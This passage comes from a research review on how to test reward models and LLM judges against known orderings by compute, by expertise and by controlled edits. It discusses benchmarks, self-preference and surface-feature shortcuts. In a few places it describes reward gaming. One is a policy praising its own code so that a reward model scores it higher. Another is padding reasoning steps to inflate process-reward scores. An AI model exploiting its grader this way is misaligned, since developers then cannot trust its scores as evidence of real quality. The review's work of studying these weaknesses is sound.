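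The researchers designed the tasks to provoke such failures, and found no similar decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The effect also differed between models, and OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with longer reasoning when the distractors were snippets of computer code. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cope better. Still, an effort ordering isn't safe to use on a new kind of question until someone has checked it there. Longer reasoning can also hurt a model that lacks the right training. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) found that an untrained audio model's performance collapsed as its reasoning grew longer.

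Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, where a reward model could be tested against the answer key instead. Orderings by effort would be most useful for open-ended work, where there is less evidence. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that training models to think at length improved their chat and creative writing. But the training used a reward model to judge answers, so the result isn't independent evidence that thinking improves writing. The paper also suggests that its reward model was poor at judging the thinking itself, which is a reason to score only the final answers.

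### More samples and more working time

A model can also use extra compute to make more attempts rather than longer ones. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compared longer thinking with self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is chosen, and with self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own work. Both methods used compute more effectively than simply allowing more thinking.

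Majority voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays. The usual substitute is best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of n answers. If the reward model under test picks the best of 16 essays, the ordering holds by construction, because its score for that essay can't be lower than its score for any of the other 15, whatever their quality. Using a different reward model to pick avoids this, but any bias the two models share will still count as quality.

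Working time is the least studied of the four. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.59) between how much 26 models wrote while working as agents on 50 tasks and how well they did. The six models that wrote least had a median score of 0.54, compared with 0.65 for the other 20, but among those 20, models that wrote more did not score higher. Because the comparison is between different models, it doesn't show whether any one agent would do better with more time.

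Patel and colleagues ran a pilot with human participants, who had five hours for 20 problems and could use any tools, including AI. The average participant scored 0.13 on the ability scale, in the middle of the leaderboard, while the top 15 scored 1.73, above every model working alone. The researchers picked those 15 by their scores, so luck exaggerates the difference. Even so, scores differed more among people with the same time limit than they did between thinking settings for most models. The pilot did not vary the time limit, and there appears to be no published study that ranks open-ended human work by hours spent and then checks whether the work that took longer was better.

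No study appears to have tested a reward model by having it score a ladder of effort settings, either. The *GIM* benchmark comes closest, since five LLM judges marked the same ladders and ranked the configurations almost identically (a correlation of 0.996). But its purpose was to rank the models being judged, and the judges had the experts' criteria or a reference answer, which a reward model scoring an essay does not have.

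### How wide must the gap be?

Differences on the ability scale convert to odds through the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. For a rough calculation, suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, that errors are independent, and that the problems separate strong from weak models at the scale's standard rate. If one setting is 0.9 units above another, then among pairs with exactly one right answer, that answer comes from the higher setting 1/(1 + e^−0.9), or 71%, of the time. So even the largest gains from low to high thinking give an ordering that is wrong in more than a quarter of such pairs. For the ordering to be right in 95% of them, the gap would have to be 2.9 units, nearly the whole distance between the best and worst configurations.

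An ordering that is right 71% of the time can expose a terrible reward model but is poor at detecting smaller flaws. A perfect reward model would agree with it on 71% of pairs, and a reward model that is right 90% of the time would agree on 67%. Telling them apart would take about 500 independent pairs. If the ordering were right 95% of the time, the two models would agree with it on 95% and 86% of pairs, and about 60 pairs would be enough.

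Geng and colleagues also found a threshold, but for training data rather than tests. They built training sets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap between the two models' average grades from GPT-4o widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model with the 32B or 14B one made the trained model worse. The researchers suspect this was because both answers were far better than anything the model in training could write, so the result doesn't show that the order was wrong. A gap wide enough for training, where errors can average out, may still be too narrow for a test that counts each inversion as a mistake.

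Widening the gap makes the test too easy for reward models, as the first *RewardBench* was for most of them. The solution is to generate candidate pairs by varying compute, then confirm their order by another method. On maths and coding tasks, the researcher can check answers against an answer key or software tests and keep only pairs in which the higher-compute answer is right and the lower-compute one is wrong. On open-ended tasks, people can compare a sample of pairs without knowing which answer used more compute. If they prefer the higher-compute answer in 95% of pairs, the ordering is reliable enough to use almost pair by pair. At 80%, it can support a test of averages, and at 60% it is hardly worth using.

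On present evidence, two orderings are good candidates. Answers from a larger model should rank above those from a model in the same family that is at most half its size, as long as both models are small. On maths or logic problems, answers produced with high reasoning effort should rank above those produced with no reasoning. Comparisons between neighbouring effort settings, two large models, or models from different families are too unreliable to use without checking each pair. The same is true of ranking answers by the number of examples in the prompt, or by output length when the prompt didn't specify it.

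Changing the model may give a more reliable ordering than changing its compute budget. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) validates an automatic safety score by comparing safety-trained models with "abliterated" versions of the same size, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests. The two groups differ in the attribute that the score should measure, and neither takes more compute to run.

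## Do reward models rank expert work above weaker work?

An author's skill, like the compute spent on an answer, can help predict which of two answers is better. If a prize-winning novelist and a student write the same scene, most people would expect the novelist's version to be better before reading either. Orderings by expertise suit essays, legal opinions and research plans, where there is little evidence that extra compute helps. But they usually hold only on average, and an author's reputation is weak evidence of the quality of any single paragraph.

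### Five sets of writing

The broadest test on prose comes from Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* Their Writing Quality Benchmark contains 4,729 comparisons between two responses to the same writing instruction, drawn from five datasets:

- **Style Mimic** pairs 150 passages by award-winning authors with imitations by creative-writing students, who had studied 20 samples of the author's work and knew what the passage should contain.
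- **Synthetic Mirror** pairs 280 paragraphs of New Yorker fiction with versions that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a summary of each paragraph.
- **Art or Artifice** has 12 New Yorker stories, each with three machine-written rivals. Three experts ranked the four versions.
- **LAMP-test** has 201 machine-written paragraphs, each with one version edited by a model and one edited by a person. Three professional writers ranked them.
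- **LM Arena** has 1,959 votes by members of the public between two machine-written responses.

Only Style Mimic and Synthetic Mirror provide known orderings in the strict sense, since the published author's version counts as better because of who wrote it, not because anyone compared the texts. In Art or Artifice and LAMP-test, the order comes from experts' readings of the texts, and in LM Arena it involves no expertise.

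The table gives the percentage of comparisons each scorer got right, where guessing would give 50%. The first four scorers are language models prompted as judges. Skywork is a trained reward model that had scored 93% on the first *RewardBench*. Pangram detects machine-written text and was not designed to judge quality. WQRM is the researchers' own reward model.

| Scorer | Style Mimic | Synthetic Mirror | Art or Artifice | LAMP-test | LM Arena | Average |
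|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.7 | 7.5 | 56.2 | 37.8 | 55.4 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.3 | 31.5 | 54.9 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| o1 | 68.7 | 25.8 | 67.4 | 39.8 | 56.7 | 51.7 |
| o3 | 67.5 | 67.7 | 85.4 | 41.4 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-8B | 34.0 | 90.3 | 68.1 | 54.2 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Pangram | 47.3 | 100.0 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| WQRM | 67.3 | 99.8 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 51.0 | 74.3 |

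Several of the averages are close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4o, however, ranked the machine's paragraph above the published author's in 92.5% of comparisons. To be wrong that consistently, it must have responded to something that separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly, and scored it in the wrong direction.

In one example, the judge compared a paragraph by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, with a machine-written version. Ernaux's narrator recalls a dinner in a smart restaurant in Tours and the resentment at being treated with contempt there. The machine's narrator announces that this was the moment when social class became visible. The judge preferred the machine's version, praising its emotional depth and complaining that Ernaux's descriptions were literal. Ernaux is known for plain description, so the judge marked her down for her style.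 Someone who had never heard of her might do the same with one paragraph out of context, and a single example proves little. The 1,120 comparisons in Synthetic Mirror are much stronger evidence.

A good result on Synthetic Mirror is weaker evidence about a reward model than a bad one. Pangram, an AI-text detector, got every comparison right, but it was close to chance when both texts were by people or both by machines. A reward model could therefore pass by recognising machine text and scoring it lower, without measuring how good the paragraphs are.

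Style Mimic rules out that shortcut because people wrote both passages. Skywork preferred the student's imitation to the original about two times in three. The best scorer, o1, chose the original 68.7% of the time, which may be closer to the best possible result than it looks. In one pair, Cheryl Strayed and a student both describe a dying mother's blue eyes in a hospital room in March, and a good reader might choose either. Nobody had readers compare the pairs blind, so we don't know how often the original is better or what a perfect reward model would score.

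### What training on expert edits added

WQRM is a small model trained on 1,000 machine-written paragraphs and expert writers' edited versions of them. It was trained both to choose the edited version of a paragraph and to predict quality scores from 1 to 10 for the versions before and after editing.

WQRM's average is 10 points above that of o3, the best prompted judge. All of that lead comes from Synthetic Mirror and LAMP-test, where WQRM scored 32 and 31 points higher. They tied on Style Mimic, and o3 did better on the other two sets. A detector can pass Synthetic Mirror, and LAMP-test comes from the same collection as WQRM's training data. So the expert edits seem to have trained WQRM to find the usual faults of machine prose, such as clichés and needless explanation, but they did not make it better than o3 at telling an excellent writer from a good imitator.

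Finding those faults is still useful. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 100 drafts with two language models, produced 20 edited versions of each, and discarded any that WQRM scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the highest-scoring edit. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, with 1 the best, so best-of-n sampling with WQRM selected versions that the writers preferred on average. Their agreement with WQRM rose with the gap in scores, from 55% for pairs that differed by half a point or less to 80% for pairs that differed by more than three points.

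A further experiment shows how testing a model against an expert ordering can become circular. The researchers added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors to the training data, all labelled 10, and 80 published paragraphs by students, all labelled 7.5. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and students 8.6, while the best language models scored about 7 even with detailed instructions. The researchers treat the award-winning authors' high scores as evidence that the model generalises. But the labels were based on the writers' standing, not on anyone's reading of the paragraphs, and the same five authors also appear in the test material, so the model may have learned to recognise literary prestige.

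### A legal judgment worth 8 points or 85

Legal work has stricter standards than fiction. Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts, have two hours to write a judgment on an invented case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska et al. (2025) gave this exam to three language models, and the official committee marked the models' judgments. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments, using criteria taken from the committee's documents and a correct analysis of the case.

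| Author of the judgment | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o | Structure (of 20): committee | Structure: GPT-4o | Use of law (of 30): committee | Use of law: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 18 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 10 | 18 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 28 |

The inversion rate is almost useless here. GPT-4o inverted one of the three pairs, putting Claude's work above GPT-4.1's, but a random order would do at least that well half the time. The score gaps are more informative. The committee put GPT-4.1 ahead of Bielik by 29 points, while GPT-4o put it ahead by three. GPT-4o gave Bielik's judgment 15 out of 20 for structure, even though the judgment lacked a complete header and the panel's signatures, was dated before the appeal it decided, and misidentified the legal issue.

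The two sets of marks were closer on language, which was scored out of 10. The committee gave 7, 7 and 3, and GPT-4o gave 8 to all three. The committee members admitted that the judgments had looked sound to them too at first glance, and that they found the errors only on careful reading. GPT-4o's marks resemble those of a reader who never read carefully, even though it had the correct analysis to compare against.

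Three judgments and one judge model, GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, can't support a general conclusion about LLM judges in law. The committee also seems to have known that machines wrote the work, which may have made it stricter. But strictness would lower all three totals. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4o's scores didn't reflect that one judgment was far worse than the others.

### Do judges prefer their own work?

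Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of the house style. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple one. Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

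The model that drew the cluttered chart might choose its own chart if asked to judge the two. This tendency of a judge to favour its own output is called self-preference, and it may explain why a judge ranks expert work too low. But a judge may also prefer its own output because that output is better, so a test for self-preference needs cases where other evidence shows the judge's output is worse. Comparisons between expert and model work can provide such cases.

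The preference could arise in at least two ways. A model might recognise its own text and favour it, and Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models do both. Or the model might have the same taste when it judges as when it writes. A model that considers a crowded chart informative will draw crowded charts and also choose them over simple ones, even without knowing who drew them. A judge that favours text it recognises as its own should not favour other models' work, while a judge that follows its taste should favour any work in the same style.

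A general preference for machine prose fits GPT-4o's result on Synthetic Mirror much better than recognition of its own text, which can't be the main reason. GPT-4o wrote half of the machine paragraphs and Claude wrote the other half. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 7.5%, so even if all its correct answers were in Claude's half, it was right on at most 15% of that half and preferred Claude's paragraphs to the published authors' at least 85% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote none of the paragraphs, preferred the machine's version in 68.5% of comparisons. Self-preference doesn't explain the Polish marks either, since GPT-4o rated Claude's judgment above the one by GPT-4.1, a model from its own developer.

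Using a more capable judge may not reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce it and could make it worse. The results on Synthetic Mirror seem to point the other way, because o3 chose the published author 67.7% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the earlier o1. But the two findings may both be right, because a judge can choose human authors more often and still favour its own writing over that of other models.

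Not every scorer built from a language model prefers machine text. Skywork chose the published author in 90.3% of the Synthetic Mirror comparisons, although it did badly when both writers were human. Such a test should use machine text from several developers and report the results for each separately, so that readers can tell whether a judge is biased against human writing or only against text from other developers' models.

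### How often do experts agree?

Experts may be wrong or disagree among themselves, though so far every disagreement with their ordering has counted against the model. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) needed thousands of pairwise judgements of AI-generated research ideas and reports. Experts could not supply that many, so the team checked whether an LLM judge could stand in for them. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of AI-generated reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs.

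Two experts agreed on 58% of judgements, while the judge agreed with an individual expert on 68%. The judge also agreed with the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

How good would the judge have to be to get those figures? Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, and that every expert picks it with the same probability *q*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

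*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.58

This gives *q* = 0.7, so even a perfect judge would agree with an individual expert only 70% of the time. The 68% agreement is close to that maximum and corresponds to a judge that is right in 95% of pairs. However, with only ten pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%. The lower end corresponds to a judge that is right in 60% of pairs, which would be worse than a typical expert.

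The calculation also shows that turning expert opinion into a firm ordering takes many readings. At *q* = 0.7, a majority of five experts picks the better report 84% of the time. If all five agree, they are right about 99% of the time, but they would all agree on only 17% of pairs. To collect 60 unanimous pairs, a developer would need about 350 pairs and 1,750 readings. In practice, pairs differ in difficulty, so the unanimous ones would mostly be easy.

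All of this assumes that one report in each pair is better. The experts may instead have wanted different things from a report, in which case more readings would measure how common each preference is. The 58% figure also doesn't show how often experts agree in general, because machines wrote both reports in each pair and the two may have been close in quality. Experts would presumably agree much more often when comparing a Polish judgment worth 37 points with one worth 8.

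Experts can also agree on which passages of a text are flawed while disagreeing on the overall verdict. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors read the same news articles and short answers. They first judged whether each text was "slop", meaning low-quality writing of the kind associated with AI, and then marked the passages at fault. Agreement between pairs of editors on the overall verdict was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.11 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But in the news articles, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another had marked.

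The two figures are not directly comparable. The overlap measure does not correct for chance, and editors who mark a lot of text will overlap often. The editors also gave their overall verdict before they marked anything. Still, the contrast suggests that comparing a faulty passage with its repair is safer than comparing two whole documents.

### Readers who want something else

Even if experts agreed perfectly, a developer might not want a reward model to follow them. WQRM, which was trained on expert edits, matched the public's votes in LM Arena on 51.0% of comparisons, no better than guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that crowd votes are noisy, which would lower every model's score. But o3 matched 59.6% of the same 1,959 votes, too far above 50% to be chance, so the votes contain some consistent preference that WQRM doesn't share. That preference might be for something trivial,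 such as length or formatting, or the public might care about plot where the experts cared about sentences.

So a developer has to say whose preferences the reward model is meant to measure. Professional writers and the person who made the request may prefer different responses, and an ordering by literary reputation tests only whether the model matches the writers' preferences.

An expert's work can be better than the alternative by one standard and worse by another. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. An ordering that put the political scientist first would therefore hold for the choice of question but fail for study design.

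### When the expert is no longer better

An ordering that puts experts above models also stops holding as models improve. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on most first attempts.

Results from research on AI itself are mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. They gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each to do the same, and the researchers' methods did worse than the agents' best methods. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the agents' results.

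*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that paper's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. One difference is that Chen and colleagues' agents could repeatedly test their methods against existing benchmarks, while Owen and Bye asked for a new idea. Both studies measured results instead of asking a judge, so both orderings are firm, but they differ, and nobody could have predicted them from job titles alone.

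An ordering that no longer holds can do harm if nobody notices. Suppose a developer's test set assumes that a designer's chart should always outscore a model's, and the developer keeps adding charts from the latest models. Once those charts are as good as the designer's, a sound reward model will sometimes score them higher, which the test counts as inversions. If the developer then retrains the reward model until the inversions disappear, it will learn to give charts lower scores because a model made them.

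The original pairs stay valid as models improve, because the clean chart is still better than the cluttered one, even once the general rule that experts outrank the current model stops holding. However, these pairs become less relevant, because a new policy no longer makes the old mistakes. The developer therefore needs new pairs, and must establish the order of each from the work's results or by blind comparison.

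### Revisions above drafts

One of the expert orderings least vulnerable to these problems ranks an expert's revision above the same expert's draft. Both versions have the same author, subject and purpose, so the author's reputation can't favor either one, and if the expert was having a bad day, it probably affected both. The revision was also an attempt to improve the draft. This ordering doesn't depend on experts being better than machines, so it will still hold when models improve.

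The closest evidence comes from experts editing machine drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues undid the expert edits in their test paragraphs, about eight in each, and restored them one at a time. WQRM's median score rose by about 0.2 with each restored edit, although it had trained only on paragraphs with none or all of the edits. This result tests WQRM more than the edits, because it assumes that each edit was an improvement. That assumption can stop holding once the machine writes better than the editor, who may then make a draft worse.

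A revision can also be worse than its draft, because authors sometimes cut good passages to meet a word limit or soften a claim to satisfy a reviewer. A second expert should therefore compare the two versions without knowing which came first, and the developer should discard pairs where that expert prefers the draft. If the revisions are consistently shorter, a reward model can pick them out by length alone.

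Comparisons between different people need more caution. The assumption that experts outperform novices can be used to test a reward model on individual pairs only if the gap is as clear as it was between the best and worst Polish judgments, or if someone has measured the result.

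## Can a reward model pass the check for the wrong reason?

Answers that took more compute or expertise to produce tend to be better, but they also tend to differ in length, layout and vocabulary. A reward model that responds only to these surface features can therefore reproduce an ordering by compute or expertise with few inversions, even though it doesn't measure quality.

A reward model can easily pass for the wrong reason on *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long answers. Many of the better answers come from large proprietary models and most of the worse ones from smaller models, and the worse answers are more often short. The paper argues that this isn't necessarily a bias, because long answers often contain more useful detail. That may well be right, but if longer answers also tend to be more useful, a correct ranking can't show whether length or usefulness produced the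 score.

### What a predictor can learn from length and punctuation

One way to measure the problem is to test how well a program guesses the labels from surface features alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built three such programs in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The first used only the word count. The second used ten simple measurements, such as the number of line breaks and the share of hedging words like "may". The third used strings of three to five characters, which pick up style and some vocabulary. The researchers trained each program on part of a label set and tested it on the rest.

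Four of the five public label sets they examined contain pairs of answers. When the programs saw both answers in a pair, the best of them chose the preferred one 62.4% of the time on both *RewardBench* and its successor. On MT-Bench, where the labels are people's votes between chatbot answers, the figure was 67.4%. The lowest figure, 54.7%, was on *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which deliberately varies the style of right and wrong answers.

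A reward model that gets 62% of *RewardBench* right looks comfortably better than guessing, but by these figures it has done no better than a program that knows nothing about the questions. The figures do not mean that the best reward models look only at the surface, since Skywork scored 93% on the first *RewardBench*, far above 62%.

The high figure for MT-Bench is harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues expected surface features to predict human votes less well than they predict labels that record which model wrote an answer. Either their theory is incomplete or people voting on open-ended answers partly prefer longer ones, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

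Trying to remove a surface feature can also leave a bias in the other direction. Chen and colleagues describe *RewardBench* as having a length control, under which the better answer should be no longer than the worse one. This rule can't have covered the whole benchmark, because the better answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs. Still, choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time, so a reward model that favors shorter answers would beat chance despite the length control. One likely contributor is the safety section, where the better response to 490 of the prompts is a refusal, and refusals are usually short.

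### When the label is an instruction

The leak can be much worse when the label records how someone produced the text. Chen and colleagues applied the same programs to a dataset that some of them had built earlier, in which the label records each answer's role in its pair. The best program picked the right answer in 99.6% of 5,078 pairs, so a score of 99% on that dataset would be no evidence that a judge has good judgement.

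Known-groups checks are vulnerable to the same problem. In *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, complexity scores followed the intended levels on average, but they also correlated with word count at 0.91. Length therefore accounts for about 83% of the variation in scores (0.91 squared), while the intended level accounts for 59%.

The three levels don't fully explain the link with length. The correlation was still 0.86 after the researchers controlled for the intended level, and it was 0.88 among the complex scenarios alone. They argue, reasonably, that some connection is unavoidable because a scenario with more steps and more conflicting information takes more words to describe. But they also accept that their measure doesn't cleanly separate complexity from length.

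The intended level could have influenced the result in two other ways. Each scenario came with notes for a later assessment, including a stated level of complexity, and the scoring software had access to parts of those notes. The software also rejected some scenarios because their scores were too low for the intended level. The records list about a hundred such rejections for one of the generating models, too few to explain the large differences between groups, but a known-groups check shouldn't discard items because their scores don't fit the expected order.

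So the check shows that the measure can recover the instruction given to the generator, not that people would find the "complex" scenarios harder. Five LLM judges gave nearly identical scores to a sample of 44 scenarios, but their agreement doesn't show this either, because they could all have been responding to length. The same problem arises when a developer asks a language model for a good answer and a bad one. The bad one may be short, blunt and full of obvious mistakes, and a reward model that ranks it lower may still miss the errors a policy would actually make.

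### Changing one thing at a time

A better test starts with one text and changes one feature of it, as the tyre ladder did. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced two such tests for language software as part of a method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the edit should not change the output, while in a directional expectation test, it should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

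"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" used tweets sent to airlines to test commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. Replacing one place name with another should not affect the verdict, but it changed Google's verdict in 20.8% of cases. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

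Chen and colleagues applied this pair of tests to LLM judges. The quality they chose was whether a scientific claim stays within its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. Widening the claim to all basins, or strengthening it by deleting "may", makes the sentence worse while changing only a few words. Reordering the clauses or changing the formatting should make no difference.

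The difficult part is deciding which edits matter. A language model used for this may miss the same things the judges miss, as may a model used to audit ladders. In an early version of the study, a second model checked whether each edit had widened the claim. It rejected all 12 strengthening edits in one batch, each time recognizing the change but treating it as unimportant.

The researchers therefore asked three people to label 478 pairs of sentences without telling them which sentence was the original. On average, any two of them agreed 85% of the time. For the final test, the researchers kept 246 edits that a majority thought made the sentence claim too much, and 96 that a majority thought made no difference. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them for mistakes, and the judges were models from other families.

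People also had to check the supposedly harmless edits. The generating model had padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim that isn't in the evidence. Of the first 46 padded or elaborated sentences, 67% differed from the originals in how much they claimed, according to a majority of the three people checking them. Filtering out padding phrases reduced this to 11%, but the three still disagreed about whether an added explanation changes a claim. The researchers eventually dropped both padding and elaboration.

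### Why one number is not enough

The study reports two quantities for each judge. Invariance, *S*, is the share of harmless edits after which the judge gives the same verdict. Sensitivity, *R*, is the share of edits that change the quality after which it gives a different one. If *J*(*x*) is the verdict on text *x* and *T* is an edit,

*S* = P(*J*(*Tx*) = *J*(*x*)) for harmless edits

*R* = P(*J*(*Tx*) ≠ *J*(*x*)) for edits that change the quality

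A judge that gives every text the same verdict is useless, but it has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0 and would pass any test of bias toward length, formatting or order. A judge that changes its verdict whenever anything changes has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1, so a high *R* also means little by itself. Averaging the two numbers doesn't help, because both judges average 0.5. Most earlier work on judges' biases measured only *S*, which psychologists would recognise as discriminant evidence.

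A trained reward model's score usually moves slightly after any edit, so testing one also requires a cut-off above which a movement counts as a change. Suppose a score moves by 0.1 when someone reformats an answer and by 0.4 when someone inserts an error. With a cut-off of 0, *S* is 0 and *R* is 1. With a cut-off of 0.2, both are 1. With a cut-off of 0.5, *S* is 1 and *R* is 0. Comparing two models at arbitrary cut-offs can therefore make the worse one look more sensitive. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a numerical grade, then compared *R* at cut-offs where *S* was at least 0.90.

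*R* also counts a change in either direction. For a reward model, it makes sense to require that the damaged text scores lower, which makes each edit a small known ordering.

### Seven steady but insensitive judges

Across the seven judges, *S* averaged 0.945 and *R* averaged 0.319, meaning the judges changed their verdicts after about 6% of harmless edits and 32% of harmful ones. The last two columns of the table break down *R* by kind of edit.

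| Judge | *S* | *R* | *R*, wider claims | *R*, stronger claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
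| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

GLM-4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout had the highest invariance and the lowest sensitivity. Anyone who tested only for bias would have ranked them as the two best judges in the study.

Every judge was better at detecting wider claims than stronger ones, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was negligible. Judges changed their verdicts 44.5% of the time when an edit turned a word like "some" into "all", but only 21% of the time when it deleted a hedge. Deletions may have been harder to detect because they left nothing in the text to attract attention. A reward model with this weakness would barely penalize a policy for dropping its caveats.

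Some of the measured sensitivity could be noise. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the same text again, it gave the same grade only 41% of the time. But at the chosen cut-off, its verdict changed after 8% of harmless edits, so noise can't explain why it changed after 56% of harmful ones.

The gap between *S* and *R* is too large to dismiss, but the evidence for it is narrow. All seven judges were prompted language models, mostly small or inexpensive ones, and the edits were to scientific claims. The average of 0.945 covers only changes to formatting, tone and clause order. It doesn't show that the judges could resist padding, because the researchers dropped the edits that would have tested this. A judge may also have registered a change too small to alter its verdict.

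The researchers credit Ribeiro and colleagues with the distinction between the two tests, and claim only to have applied it systematically to judges. Their statement that nobody had measured a judge's sensitivity before is too strong, because others, including Shen and colleagues in 2024, had already tested reward models with edits that change meaning, and *RM-Bench* contains pairs that differ by a single wrong word. The study adds a measurement of both quantities on the same judges, with people deciding which edits matter. Its abstract describes how the two kinds of overclaiming respond when a writer is told to be accurate, but the researchers had not yet run that experiment.

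### Edits that should leave the ranking alone

Some edits may affect an answer's quality without affecting which of two answers is better. For example, ten quotation marks around an answer make it look odd, so a lower score might be fair. But if both answers in a pair get the same quotation marks, their order should not change. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models keep the order of *RewardBench* pairs under 28 kinds of edit, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation.

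The most revealing edit was to the benchmark's maths section, where the format alone gave away which solution was correct. Every correct solution presented its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under a heading that read "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. Accuracy was still well above 50%, so the reward models were responding to the mathematics as well as the format, but the original score greatly overstated their mathematical ability.

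Accuracy fell for every type of reward model tested, and some edits pushed it below 50%. The trained reward model that scored highest on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits. Some edits were adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct code and "good" to every line of the incorrect code. A policy that learned to praise its own work would produce something similar, though few developers would expect such comments in practice.

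These tests measure invariance, so a reward model that ranked pairs at random would pass because its accuracy would not drop after an edit. Wu and colleagues therefore report the accuracy after each edit as well as the drop.

### Padding a chain of reasoning

Length matters in a different way for process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) altered 4,687 mathematical solutions in three ways that should not affect correctness. They inserted steps that repeated earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and added confident words such as "clearly".

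If the score for a solution is the average over its steps, we can calculate when repetition pays. Suppose a solution has *k* steps with an average score of *r*, and someone adds *m* steps with an average score of *r*′. The overall score changes by

*m*/(*k* + *m*) × (*r*′ − *r*)

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, padding raises it whenever the added steps score above the existing average. For example, a wrong solution might have four steps that score 0.9 and one false step that scores 0.1, for an average of 0.74. Adding five harmless restatements that score 0.9 each would raise the average to 0.82. If a correct solution to the same problem scores 0.80, the wrong solution now ranks above it, even though the padding neither hid nor corrected the mistake.

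Padding raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of solutions. Math-Shepherd was more vulnerable to reordering, which raised its score by more than 10% for 32.8% of solutions. Confident words had less effect on both models.

Padding can weaken the link between a reward model's scores and correctness without raising the scores. If padding raised every score by the same amount, the order of the solutions would not change, so Shihab and colleagues also measured how well scores correlated with correctness. Padding lowered Math-Shepherd's average score slightly, but it reduced this correlation from 0.38 to 0.25. Adding neutral filler at random reduced it by only 0.01.

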